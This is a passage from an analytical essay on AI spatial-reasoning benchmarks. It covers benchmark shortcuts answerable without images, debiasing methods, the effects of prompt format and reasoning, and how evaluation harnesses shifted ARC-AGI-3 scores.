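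The test also barely measures exact geometry. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a description of the test by the independent research group Epoch AI, notes that the scoring doesn't measure how far the two drawings overlap. An agent could draw a long, narrow bedroom as a square and lose no points, as long as the size ranking stayed the same. It could also draw the whole apartment in mirror image, because the scoring ignores reflection as well as rotation. Ignoring rotation is harmless because a reader can turn the plan around, but someone following a mirrored plan would turn left to find a bathroom on the right. In the four-picture task, GPT-6 Astra Pro also misses reflected rooms much more often than people do.

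So the tie is good evidence that models can now combine many partial views into a rough map of which rooms connect, but not that they can locate the walls. Combining views in this way was one of the skills they lacked in repeated tests in 2025.

### Finding mistakes in flat-pack furniture

Scores have risen even faster on the Furniture Assembly Benchmark, which Epoch AI published on 23 September 2026. DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a short Chinese news item, describes the benchmark as 60 photographs of IKEA furniture deliberately assembled wrongly. The model has to identify the mistake in each photograph by comparing it with the assembly instructions.

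Before settling on this design, the researchers acted as the AI's robot, asking it what to do and following its instructions almost to the letter (Ethnos, *AI vs IKEA*, 2026). Greg Burnham of Epoch AI said the results were often chaotic. Asking models to identify the mistake instead gives them all the same photographs and makes their answers easier to compare.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the best model of November 2025 found 28% of the mistakes and GPT-6 Astra found about 80%. Sixty photographs are enough to show that this improvement is real. If each photograph counts once, the 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 41% for the older model and about 68% to 88% for Astra. But these reports compare models only with one another, so they show rapid progress but don't show that models match people. Astra also takes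 a median of about three minutes per photograph, which is still too slow to help someone as they build.

gen-ai.news gives a bracket facing the wrong way as an example of the kind of mistake involved. This seems to conflict with Astra Pro's 7% on turned objects in the four-picture task. However, the furniture test supplies a drawing of the correct arrangement, and the model knows that something in the photograph is wrong. In the four-picture task it has neither advantage.

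*Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), another furniture test, shows a wide gap between people and models. It asks multiple-choice questions about videos of people assembling furniture, such as which parts connect and in what order. People answered more than 94% correctly and the best model about 41%, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. Following a loose panel through a video differs from checking a photograph against a manual, so models could be good at one and bad at the other. The models in the study are also from GPT-5's generation, when the best score on Epoch AI's test was still 28%. Astra and Gemini 4 have not been tested on the videos, so the 53-point gap applies only to last year's models.

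### How much of each gap has closed

Scores on VSI-Bench, the set of questions about videos of rooms, have also risen since late 2024. The table lists them with scores on other tests that researchers have given to both older and newer models.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | People | Share of the older gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 0.362 (GPT-5.5) | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 0.586 | 100% |
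| VSI-Bench | 46% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 68.8% (SenseNova-SI) | 79% | 69% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, all parts | 30.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 93.1% | 37% |
| Four-picture task | 24.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) | 39.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro) | 83.3% | 26% |

The first row covers about five months and the second more than a year. The last two compare models that OpenAI released only about two months apart, which is a short time in which to close a quarter of a gap.

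The four-picture result is also less likely than the others to reflect training for the test. When a test has been public for a while, developers can train on similar questions, and scores may rise without much change in the underlying skill. Cao and colleagues published the four-picture task in October 2026, after OpenAI had released both models, so OpenAI can't have trained either on the published questions.

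The exception is turned objects, on which every model in that study, old or new, scored between 5% and 10%. Astra Pro can therefore have gained at most about five points over its predecessor on these, and nearly all of its improvement came from other kinds of change, such as swapped or missing objects. If any part of the spatial gap is persistent, the evidence so far points most strongly to this one, although it covers only two model generations.

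### The claim that the human lead has gone

According to Sina's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026), Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote on 6 September 2026 that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that Astra had closed the gap. Earlier that day, an independent researcher had reported that Astra answered every question correctly on his own spatial test, which all previous language models had failed. He concluded that the problem of vision in language models was solved.

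GPT-6 Astra's average on a group of three-dimensional and multi-view tests is within five points of the human average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model was more efficient than the median person on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments.

But Power's claim covers spatial reasoning as a whole, so one sound test with a wide gap is enough to refute it, and there are several. Astra or its Pro version trails people by more than 40 points on both the four-picture task and the physical-space questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and by 21 points on 3D visual grounding. Even on Blueprint-Bench 2, where Google's model drew level with people, Astra remained slightly behind. Power could fairly say that humans no longer lead on many of the tests people were citing a year earlier.

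### Why there is always a test that models fail

Power's critics can cite the four-picture task partly because its makers designed it around the errors of current models. Researchers often design tests this way because they have little reason to publish one that every model passes. They also stop using old tests once scores approach the maximum. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often calibrated to what AI could do before rather than to human performance.

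This selection can make a shrinking weakness look permanent. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of spatial question and models match people on 900 of them. Researchers build a test from the other 100 and report a gap of 40 points. A year later models match people on 980, so researchers build a new test from the remaining 20 and again report a gap of 40 points. Someone who reads only the latest papers sees no progress, although four fifths of the weaknesses have disappeared.

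Petersson and colleagues designed Blueprint-Bench to find a blind spot that ordinary photographs could reveal, and wrote that success would be meaningful progress towards AI that understands physical space. In the same month that a model tied with the human score, the four-picture task showed a new gap that sceptics could cite.

Although a low score on a new test may hide progress, a rising score on an old one may exaggerate it. Developers choose which results to put in a launch announcement, and Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, much as schools teach to an exam.

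Those who think the gap is real can reasonably reply that selecting for questions that models fail should also turn up many that people fail, such as multiplying long numbers in one's head. Yet researchers keep finding spatial questions that models fail and people answer correctly more than 80% or 90% of the time. If models reasoned about space much as people do, such questions should be rare.

Part of the answer is that test makers also select questions people find easy, as *Humanity's Sixth Sense* did. When two kinds of mind have different strengths, a tester can find questions that favor either one. Gemini 3 Flash beats people by ten points at tracking movement through a written description, and a test made up only of such questions would make people look weak at spatial reasoning.

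That explains why such questions exist, but not why so many of them concern the same few skills. Different teams found models weak at rotation in 2025 and again in 2026, using different pictures and newer models the second time. If the failures were scattered differences between people and machines, we would expect the weak skills to vary more between tests.

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested a reason why some tasks are easy for people but hard for machines. It was easier to make computers match adults at checkers than to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills without effort and call them easy. On this view, questions that are easy for people and hard for models should be especially common in spatial reasoning, though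 this doesn't mean models can't learn to answer them.

A better measure of progress would be how often models fail everyday spatial questions that people get right. Researchers could collect the questions before seeing any model's answers and report the share that each new model fails. A falling share would show that the weakness was shrinking, even if someone could still build a test from the remaining failures.

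## Questions that can be answered without looking at the image

A model's score on everyday spatial questions measures its spatial ability only if the right answers depend on the image, and often they don't. Most refrigerators are about as tall as a person, so a model can estimate the height of one it hasn't seen. Shortcuts like this raise models' scores and can make the gap between models and people look smaller than it is. Anyone who blames the gap on faulty tests therefore has to account for the fact that fixing this fault may widen it.

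### How the text gives answers away

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shortcuts that come from general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, from those that come from patterns in a particular test. In VSI-Bench, the set of questions about videos of rooms, more than half of the counting answers are "2". CV-Bench, another test built from templates, includes questions about which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42.

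Partial credit makes the counting pattern more useful, because an answer of 2 still gets 0.4 when the true count is 3. According to *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilds VSI-Bench with corrected answers, a program that always answers "2" scores 62% on the original counting questions. People score at least 94% on them.

Object sizes are even easier to guess. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical program, to answer VSI-Bench's size questions using only the text. It scored 61.4%, mostly by predicting the average size for each type of object. This works well for dishwashers, which average 90 cm in the test with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, but less well for ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. The program had an advantage over people because it had learned from the answers to other questions in the test. But people averaged only about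 50% across the three measurement tasks, so a model that matches them at measurement may hardly be using the video.

Using knowledge of typical sizes is sometimes legitimate. Film from a single moving camera doesn't determine the absolute size of anything in it, so a good enough doll's house would look the same as a real house. To judge size, a viewer needs to know how big something in the scene usually is. It becomes a shortcut when the viewer gives an object's typical size and ignores the picture.

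*ReVSI* tested whether models could answer without visual information by replacing every frame with a black one. Several models, including the open model InternVL3.5, still scored surprisingly well on questions about object size. For counting questions, the researchers instead removed every frame that showed the object being counted, so the correct answer was zero. Models with extra spatial training often still gave a number above zero.

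### Thirteen benchmarks without their pictures

The simplest check is to withhold the images from a strong model. In *OVO-S-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 only the questions and answer options from their own benchmark and from a fifth of each of 12 others. The table shows results for seven of the 13 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 without pictures | Chance level | Advantage in points |
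|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 67.5% | 25.0% | +42.5 |
| STI-Bench | 37.1% | 20.0% | +17.1 |
| SpatialTree-Bench | 32.1% | 21.9% | +10.3 |
| MindCube | 39.7% | 32.5% | +7.2 |
| OVO-S-Bench | 37.1% | 31.3% | +5.8 |
| MMSI-Bench | 25.8% | 27.0% | −1.2 |
| VSI-Bench | 27.1% | 29.3% | −2.2 |

EmbSpatial-Bench tests simple relations in a single indoor picture, such as whether one object is above another or closer than it. Li and colleagues note that when the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best models, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max, scored 36% and 49%, while people scored 90%. GPT-5.4 beat both models without the pictures they had been given, so a rise of nearly 20 points on this benchmark doesn't have to mean that models see any better.

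At the other end of the table, the scores slightly below chance are within the error expected from samples of a few hundred questions. VSI-Bench comes last despite its obvious patterns, partly because the sample probably left out the counting and size questions, since 498 is exactly a fifth of the number of multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench. GPT-5.4 also had no opportunity to learn the patterns. It could use what it already knew about rooms, but it couldn't know which objects tend to come first in this test's questions about order of appearance.

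### The Test-Set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues designed the Test-Set Stress-Test to find out how much a model could learn from a test's text alone. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test's questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds, without any pictures. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B.
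3. Have the model answer the questions in the remaining fold, again without pictures.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out, so that every question has an answer from a model that never trained on it.

Each question $x$ then gets a bias score, $s(x)$. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the same mean relative accuracy that VSI-Bench uses. If the model, without seeing the video, answers 90 cm for a dishwasher that measures 92 cm, the question gets the maximum score of 1.

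The average bias score includes whatever the model knew beforehand. To isolate what it learned from the other folds, Brown and colleagues subtract its average score before fine-tuning, $s_0(x)$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left(s(x) - s_0(x)\right)$$

The average score rose about 18 points on VSI-Bench, from 24.7 to 42.7, and 13.1 points on CV-Bench. The VSI-Bench gain shrank by less than a point when Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about each room in the same fold. They needed this check because the model could learn about the room rather than the test if questions about the same room landed in different folds.

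The stress test reveals problems that withholding the pictures alone would miss. The makers of the MMStar benchmark selected questions that need vision. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored close to guessing on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge with images, the model learned almost nothing from the other folds. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, mostly by using existing knowledge of the subjects. Test makers therefore need to check both what a model can learn from the other folds and what it can already answer without the images.

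The problem that the stress test measures can arise even when developers follow the rule against training on test answers, because training questions made from the same templates contain the same patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 such questions about rooms that aren't in VSI-Bench. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so very little of the improvement clearly required looking. This doesn't prove that nearly all of the improvement came from shortcuts, because the model may rely on different evidence when it has the video.

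### Removing the questions that give themselves away

Brown and colleagues' procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, deletes a batch of the questions with the highest bias scores, runs the stress test again on the rest, and repeats. It stops after deleting a set number of questions, or when no remaining question scores above a chosen threshold. The test has to be rerun because each deletion changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For example, if a test maker deletes enough questions whose answer is "2", then "3" may become the best blind guess.

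They made the published VSI-Bench-Debiased more simply, with hand-written rules for each type of question. One rule uses how close an object's size is to the average for its type. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The table shows how three models scored before and after, including Cambrian-S, a video model for spatial reasoning introduced in *Cambrian-S* (2025).

| Model | With video | Without video | Difference between the two |
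|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 → 31.3 | 25.9 → 20.3 | 10.8 → 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned on similar questions | 57.1 → 48.7 | 44.7 → 32.0 | 12.4 → 16.7 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 → 58.3 | 46.9 → 32.3 | 19.2 → 26.0 |

For the two models with spatial training, the blind score fell much further than the sighted one, so more of what remained depended on the video. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the difference between the two scores almost unchanged, at 12.4 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video and 19.4 for Cambrian-S. When Brown and colleagues ran the automatic procedure separately within each question type, it raised the fine-tuned model's difference to between 14.1 and 14.7, higher than with random deletion but lower than with the hand-written rules.

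People averaged 79% on the original test. If they scored the same on the smaller test, their lead over the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video would grow from 22 points to 30. However, Brown and colleagues report no human score for the remaining questions, and people would probably lose points too, because they also rely on typical sizes and the rules kept more of the objects with unusual sizes. The rules also changed the balance of the test by removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

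Other researchers now use the smaller, debiased version of VSI-Bench to show that their models rely on the visual input. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 62.7 and 63.3 on the full benchmark and only 6.3 points lower each on the debiased version. This is encouraging, since Cambrian-S lost 7.8 points from a similar starting score. But a model's score can fall because shortcuts no longer work or because the remaining questions are harder, and only testing it without the visual input on both versions can distinguish these explanations.

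### Why blind scores can fall below chance

Filtering can also push a model's score without visual input below chance. While building OVO-S-Bench, Li and colleagues ran a text-only model on draft questions and revised or dropped those it could answer. Without video, GPT-5.4 later scored 9.5% on questions about whether an object had changed and 10% on questions about relative speed. Random guessing would average 25% on both.

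Suppose a text-only model always picks the most plausible-sounding of four options and gets 40% of the draft questions right. If the benchmark's makers delete those questions, the most plausible-sounding option is wrong in every question that remains. A second model with similar common sense can then do worse than guessing because it tends to pick those options, much as models tend to pick the distractors in the four-picture task.

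A blind score below chance therefore doesn't prove that the text contains no clues to the answer. A model that learned to avoid the plausible option could guess among the other three and get a third of these questions right without seeing anything. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns like this, and they didn't rerun the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

Item-by-item filtering also missed some questions in OVO-S-Bench. Without the video, GPT-5.4 chose the right way around an obstacle 64% of the time, although there were only 22 such questions. Their options describe routes in ordinary language, and some routes sound more sensible than others.

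A different filter deletes questions that a strong model answers correctly *with* the pictures. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 explains how this can create an illusion of progress. If a model gets 70% of the questions right, with its errors falling at random, and the test makers keep only the 30% it got wrong, it scores zero on what remains. An equally good model then scores 70%. Real errors aren't that random, but any randomness will make later models appear to improve. shash42 advises test makers to look for the simplest way to raise a score, since developers will eventually find it.

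### A test of spatial memory that needed no sense of space

Testing a model without the images can't reveal shortcuts that depend on the images. *Cambrian-S* checked existing video tests by giving models no picture, a single frame or captions, and found that many of the tests needed little spatial reasoning. It then introduced two tests of "spatial supersensing", which roughly means building a model of the world from a continuous stream of video and using it to predict what comes next. The videos in these tests last from ten minutes to four hours, so that a model has to accumulate evidence over time.

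In the recall test, an out-of-place object such as a teddy bear appears at four points in a long video, perhaps on a bed, in a bathtub, by a sink and on a floor. The solver has to pick the order in which the four places appeared from four options. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) solved this with a method called NoSense, which uses SigLIP, a system that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. NoSense checks one frame per second and keeps the four that best match "teddy bear". It then compares each of them with the names of the four places and chooses the option whose order fits best.

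NoSense was right 98.3% of the time on ten-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones. Cambrian-S scored 45% on ten-minute videos and 40% on one-hour ones. NoSense has no map of the rooms and doesn't track anything between frames, so the test doesn't require either ability.

When a test has a shortcut, a low score can be as misleading as a high one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 41.5% on the one-hour videos. If matching pictures with words is enough to pass, this score may only show that Gemini had trouble finding four frames among thousands, not that it has poor spatial memory.

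In the counting test, a model has to count the different objects of a given type, such as chairs, in a long video. Cambrian-S starts a new segment whenever a frame differs sharply from what it predicted, counts the objects in each segment, and adds up the counts. This method works only if the video never returns to the same room. Udandarao and colleagues joined copies of each ten-minute video end to end, which doesn't change the correct count. With two extra copies, Cambrian-S's score fell from 42% to 3.6%, and with five it fell to zero. Its counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

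The Cambrian-S team replied that the experiments were sound, but they disagreed about the recall test. They compared it to hiding a sentence in a long document to test a language model's attention. A search command can find the sentence instantly, they argued, but the test still measures something about the language model. They also said they had meant the model to watch the video before learning the question, which NoSense doesn't do.

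A version of NoSense could easily satisfy that rule by storing SigLIP's description of every frame (14,400 for a four-hour video) and searching the descriptions once it received the question. The comparison with a search command is fairer, since a general model that passed unaided would show that it can remember a long video, though not that it understands space. The team conceded the point about the counting test, and said they had left out repeated rooms because including them would make a general solution much harder to find.

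A follow-up benchmark, *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (2026), tests whether models recognise the same place from a different viewpoint, which is hard to do by matching single frames. Current models do poorly on it and tend to rely on comparing flat images.

### Rankings change more than the human lead

Shortcuts don't help every model equally, so they can put models in the wrong order. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation*, from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, examines how VSI-Bench scores depend on the source of the scene, the type of object, the value of the correct answer and basic visual properties of the video. Its measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a factor $F$, a model's score $S$ and the other factors $G$, it compares

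$$I(F;S) \quad \text{with} \quad I(F;S \mid G)$$

where the quantity on the right is what $F$ still reveals about the score once the other factors are known. Suppose models do badly on videos from one collection, but only because its rooms contain more chairs to count. The collection then tells us a lot about the score by itself and almost nothing once we know the correct answers. Several apparent influences disappeared in this way, while the type of object and the value of the answer remained strong.

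The study then reweights the questions to cancel out the influences that remain. The resulting score, FN-VSI, ranks the models in a substantially different order. As an invented example, suppose 53% of counting questions have the answer "2". Model A gets 90% of these right and 40% of the others, while model B gets 68% and 62%. Model A scores higher overall, 66.5% to 65.2%. If the questions with the answer "2" count for only a quarter of the score, model B scores higher, 63.5% to 52.5%. A person who gets 95% of both groups right scores 95% under either weighting.

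The reweighting reflects differences in difficulty as well as shortcuts, because counting nine chairs is harder than counting two. But it shows that a small lead on VSI-Bench can depend on the mix of questions. *ReVSI* found even larger changes. On its rebuilt questions, every proprietary model it tested kept or improved its score, while open models fell by up to 40%. Models with extra spatial training also gained less over their base models than they had on VSI-Bench. VSI-Bench had made the open models look more competitive than they were, although some of the change comes from correcting wrong answers in the benchmark and ensuring that models receive the frames they need.

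Because the proprietary models' scores held steady, removing shortcuts also doesn't widen the human lead over every model. But shortcuts can't have produced that lead. On OVO-S-Bench, people score 92.2% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 59.2%. If Gemini gained as much from the text alone as GPT-5.4 did, 5.8 points, removing that gain would widen the gap from 33 points to about 39. The four-picture task uses the same instruction for every question, so the wording can't reveal which picture is wrong.

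Claims that models have nearly caught up with people are more vulnerable to this problem. SenseNova-SI came within about ten points of people on VSI-Bench after a great deal of spatial training, and Brown and colleagues found that with such training, scores without visual input rose almost as fast as scores with it. Gemini 4 Carbon's tie with the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2 is harder to explain this way, because a model that draws a floor plan without seeing the photographs should score close to zero.

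## How question format, prompts and surrounding software change scores

Shortcuts make scores too high, but other faults in a test can hide an ability that a model has. A model might work out where an object is and still lose the mark because it reached its output limit or the surrounding software deleted its notes. If faults like these produced most of the gap, low scores wouldn't show a missing ability, and the argument's third premise would fail. The cleanest check is to change one thing about a test while keeping the questions and the model the same. Few studies manage this completely, so how much their results show depends on what else changed.

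### Choosing an answer or writing one

In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) asked 1,400 questions about cluttered photographs, once with four answer options and once requiring a written answer. The best model score fell from 54.9% with options to 40.9% without, and the human score fell from 87.6% to 64.9%.

The highest scores in the two formats came from different models. InternVL3.5-72B, a large open model, scored 54.9% with options, and GPT-5-mini scored 40.9% without them. Comparing each model's scores across formats shows the effect of the format more clearly. The middle column below rescales the multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero, as Cai and colleagues did.

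| Solver | Four options | Four options, corrected for guessing | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9% | 39.9% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3% | 39.1% | 40.9% |
| People | 87.6% | 83.4% | 64.9% |

Without answer options, GPT-5-mini's score fell by no more than the loss of lucky guesses could explain. A solver that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 55% right with four options and 40% without them. InternVL lost much more than that, so it either used the options to narrow down the answer or had trouble expressing what it knew. People also lost more than guessing explains, perhaps because a written question doesn't always make clear which detail the answer needs. Their scores fell more than GPT-5-mini's, which shrank the human lead from 33 points to 24.

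The two formats also used different settings. With answer options, a model could produce at most ten tokens, which left no room to reason in writing. Without them, it could produce 1,200, and its word choice was set to be more random. GPT-5-mini's score may have held steady without options because the extra room to reason made up for the harder format. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the written answers. On a sample of 240, it agreed with the majority of three human markers 88% of the time, but only 71% of the time on questions about size and scale.

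Changing the answer format can also change what a question tests. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) reports that leading models got more than 85% of distance comparisons right when they chose between options, but did much worse when they had to estimate distances as numbers. Someone can see that a lamp is closer than a bookcase without knowing that it is 1.8 metres away, and people are poor at estimating distances in metres too. The lower scores may therefore reflect the different task rather than the format.

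In *Show, Don't Tell*, the best image generator, GPT Image 2, scored 54.5 when it answered with pictures, while GPT-5.4 scored 61.0 in words and people scored 87.8. These scores don't support the idea that models know spatial answers that they can't put into words but might be able to draw. They don't rule it out either, because GPT Image 2 and GPT-5.4 differ in more than how they answer.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

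Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers usually helps with mathematics. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also helps with spatial questions. The researchers ran 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. The questions, options, length limit and scoring stayed the same. Across several families of models, asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by about three points on average.

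Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open model on which many others are built, fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. It did worse on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, and its largest drop was nearly eight points, on CV-Bench's questions about depth and distance. Kancheti and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models and found a much smaller effect.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7% | 59.7% |
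| ViGoRL-7B-Spatial | 62.5% | 60.7% |
| TreeVGR-7B | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | 60.6% |

ViGoRL and TreeVGR are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in spatial reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues find that when these models reason first, they score 2.0 and 1.6 points lower than the base model does without reasoning. With the plain prompt, all three models score within 0.2 points of one another, so nearly all of the deficit appears only when the trained models write out their reasoning. Their average scores don't show that the training either damaged or improved their spatial ability.

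GThinker, another descendant of the same model, scored 62.5% with the prompt it had trained on but 39.4% with the plain one, because it often answered the plain prompt with blank lines until it reached the length limit. The lower score alone would make it look much worse at spatial reasoning than its relatives.

Written reasoning seems to hurt by giving a model more opportunity to settle on what is usually true instead of what the picture shows. One experiment replaced every picture with a plain grey image and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was then always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time with the plain prompt and 43% of the time when it had to reason first. ViGoRL, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank picture and gave its coordinates. *SpatialImaginer* describes another way written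 reasoning can fail, in which the model loses track of whose left and right it is using or which objects match across views.

The effect isn't universal. In *SpatialTree* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.1 with its built-in reasoning on and 41.4 with it off. Reasoning raised its score for locating things from 47.0 to 61.6 but hardly changed its score for orientation. Wasi and colleagues found that models with built-in reasoning usually beat their ordinary versions, but that prompting a model to think step by step often lowered its accuracy. The GPT-5 models may have reasoned internally under both prompts, which would explain why the wording mattered so little.

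Whatever the explanation, three points is small compared with a human lead of 30 or 40. Prompts can change the ranking of models with similar scores, but they don't account for the gap between models and humans.

### The same task in pictures and in text

Replacing the pictures with text has a larger effect. In 2024 Ramakrishnan and colleagues made a picture version and a text version of most of the tasks in their benchmark, SPACE. The text version shows a scene as a grid of characters, in which a 0 might be an empty square and a B a blue dot. GPT-4o averaged 40.1% on the small-scale tasks with pictures and 65.2% with text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 43.8% to 64.5%.

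Some of the text tasks are easier than their picture versions. For instance, the picture version of mental rotation uses solid block figures, but the text version only rotates a flat grid. Ramakrishnan and colleagues name three tasks with this problem and say the two versions of the other tasks match closely. The table shows four of the closely matched tasks, with a chance level of 25%.

| Task | GPT-4o, pictures | GPT-4o, text | People, pictures | People, text |
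|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking another perspective | 26.5% | 55.5% | 80% | 75% |
| Finding targets in a grid | 70.2% | 98.8% | 95% | 96% |
| Recalling the order in which boxes were tapped | 68.0% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two grids of dots by a rule | 40.5% | 93.5% | 98% | 98% |

GPT-4o added the grids almost as well as people when it was given them as text instead of pictures. A low score with pictures on that task is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons about positions. On perspective taking, text doubled GPT-4o's score but still left it 20 points behind people.

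Text helped much less on the large-scale tasks, which require learning the layout of a place by travelling through it. When asked for the direction from one landmark to another, GPT-4o scored 29.5% with a series of small overhead maps and 28.7% with the same maps as text. Perception therefore explains much of the failure on single grids but not the failure to combine many partial views. Human scores fell from 83% to 67% with text because people find long grids of characters hard to read, so a format that suits models can be unfair to people.

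These models are two years old. The closest repetition from 2026 is *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), which tests models on grid puzzles solved one step at a time. Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% from text alone and 2.8% when it also received pictures of the puzzles. The model still had all the information in the text, so the pictures must have interfered with its use of that information. This result comes from one mid-sized model that scored low in both conditions, so it can't show how much pictures still lower the best models' scores.

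*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives some evidence that spatial tasks in text can test more than symbol manipulation, because models trained on images can use something they learned from those images to solve them, at least in the models it tested. When a component linked to vision was removed from the models' internal activity, their performance dropped on written tasks that encourage picturing a scene but stayed largely intact on tasks that only involve manipulating symbols.

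### What the surrounding software remembers

Models increasingly take tests inside a harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The clearest example of a harness affecting scores is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people needed, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

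ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each request, except for any notes the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
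| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised and the 62.7% that many reports compared it with came from runs at different effort settings. Changing the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 60 at medium effort. Effort mattered a lot in the standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter, perhaps because a model that thinks longer writes better notes, which it needs only if it is about to lose everything else. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness.

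The adapter both preserves reasoning and condenses the history, so it is unclear from these results which change helped more. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with the same two changes. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official harness.

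Testing a model with the adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the adapter keeps what the model has already worked out, as a person's memory does between moves. According to ARC Prize, it supplies no hints about the games. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every turn except for a few jotted notes would also play badly, but nobody would attribute that to a poor grasp of the game. The objection in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* still has some merit, since a claim about "the model" should specify the software that the model needs.

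The model also affected the score. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so even Astra's lower score is much higher than either. Strands Agents reports that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.2% to 99.95%. That result is comparable with ARC Prize's only if both used the same unpublished games.

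### How far the games test spatial reasoning

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of how efficiently a player learns from experience, but it does not count thinking. Someone who presses a button just to see what happens has used an action, while a model can consider hundreds of possibilities in its reasoning without affecting its score.

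Astra did so well partly because it used the compact symbolic descriptions that Marcus welcomed. It invented a shorthand for the state of the board, matched each operation to the exact control that produced it, and used these notes to plan its moves. The notes record a spatial layout as structured parts that the model can recombine, much as the first premise requires.

Yet a player can write them without seeing anything. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for open-source entries to a small language model that plays by writing Python code, with the game state stored as variables. The Strands harness also completed every level without screenshots. When positions arrive as exact values on a flat grid, the player doesn't have to judge depth, match objects between camera views or recognise a chair from behind. ARC Prize describes the games as tests of exploration, modelling, goal-setting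 and planning. Astra can therefore master the games and still miss nearly all the turned objects in the four-picture task. Like its success with design software, this suggests that it mainly struggles to work out a layout from pictures.

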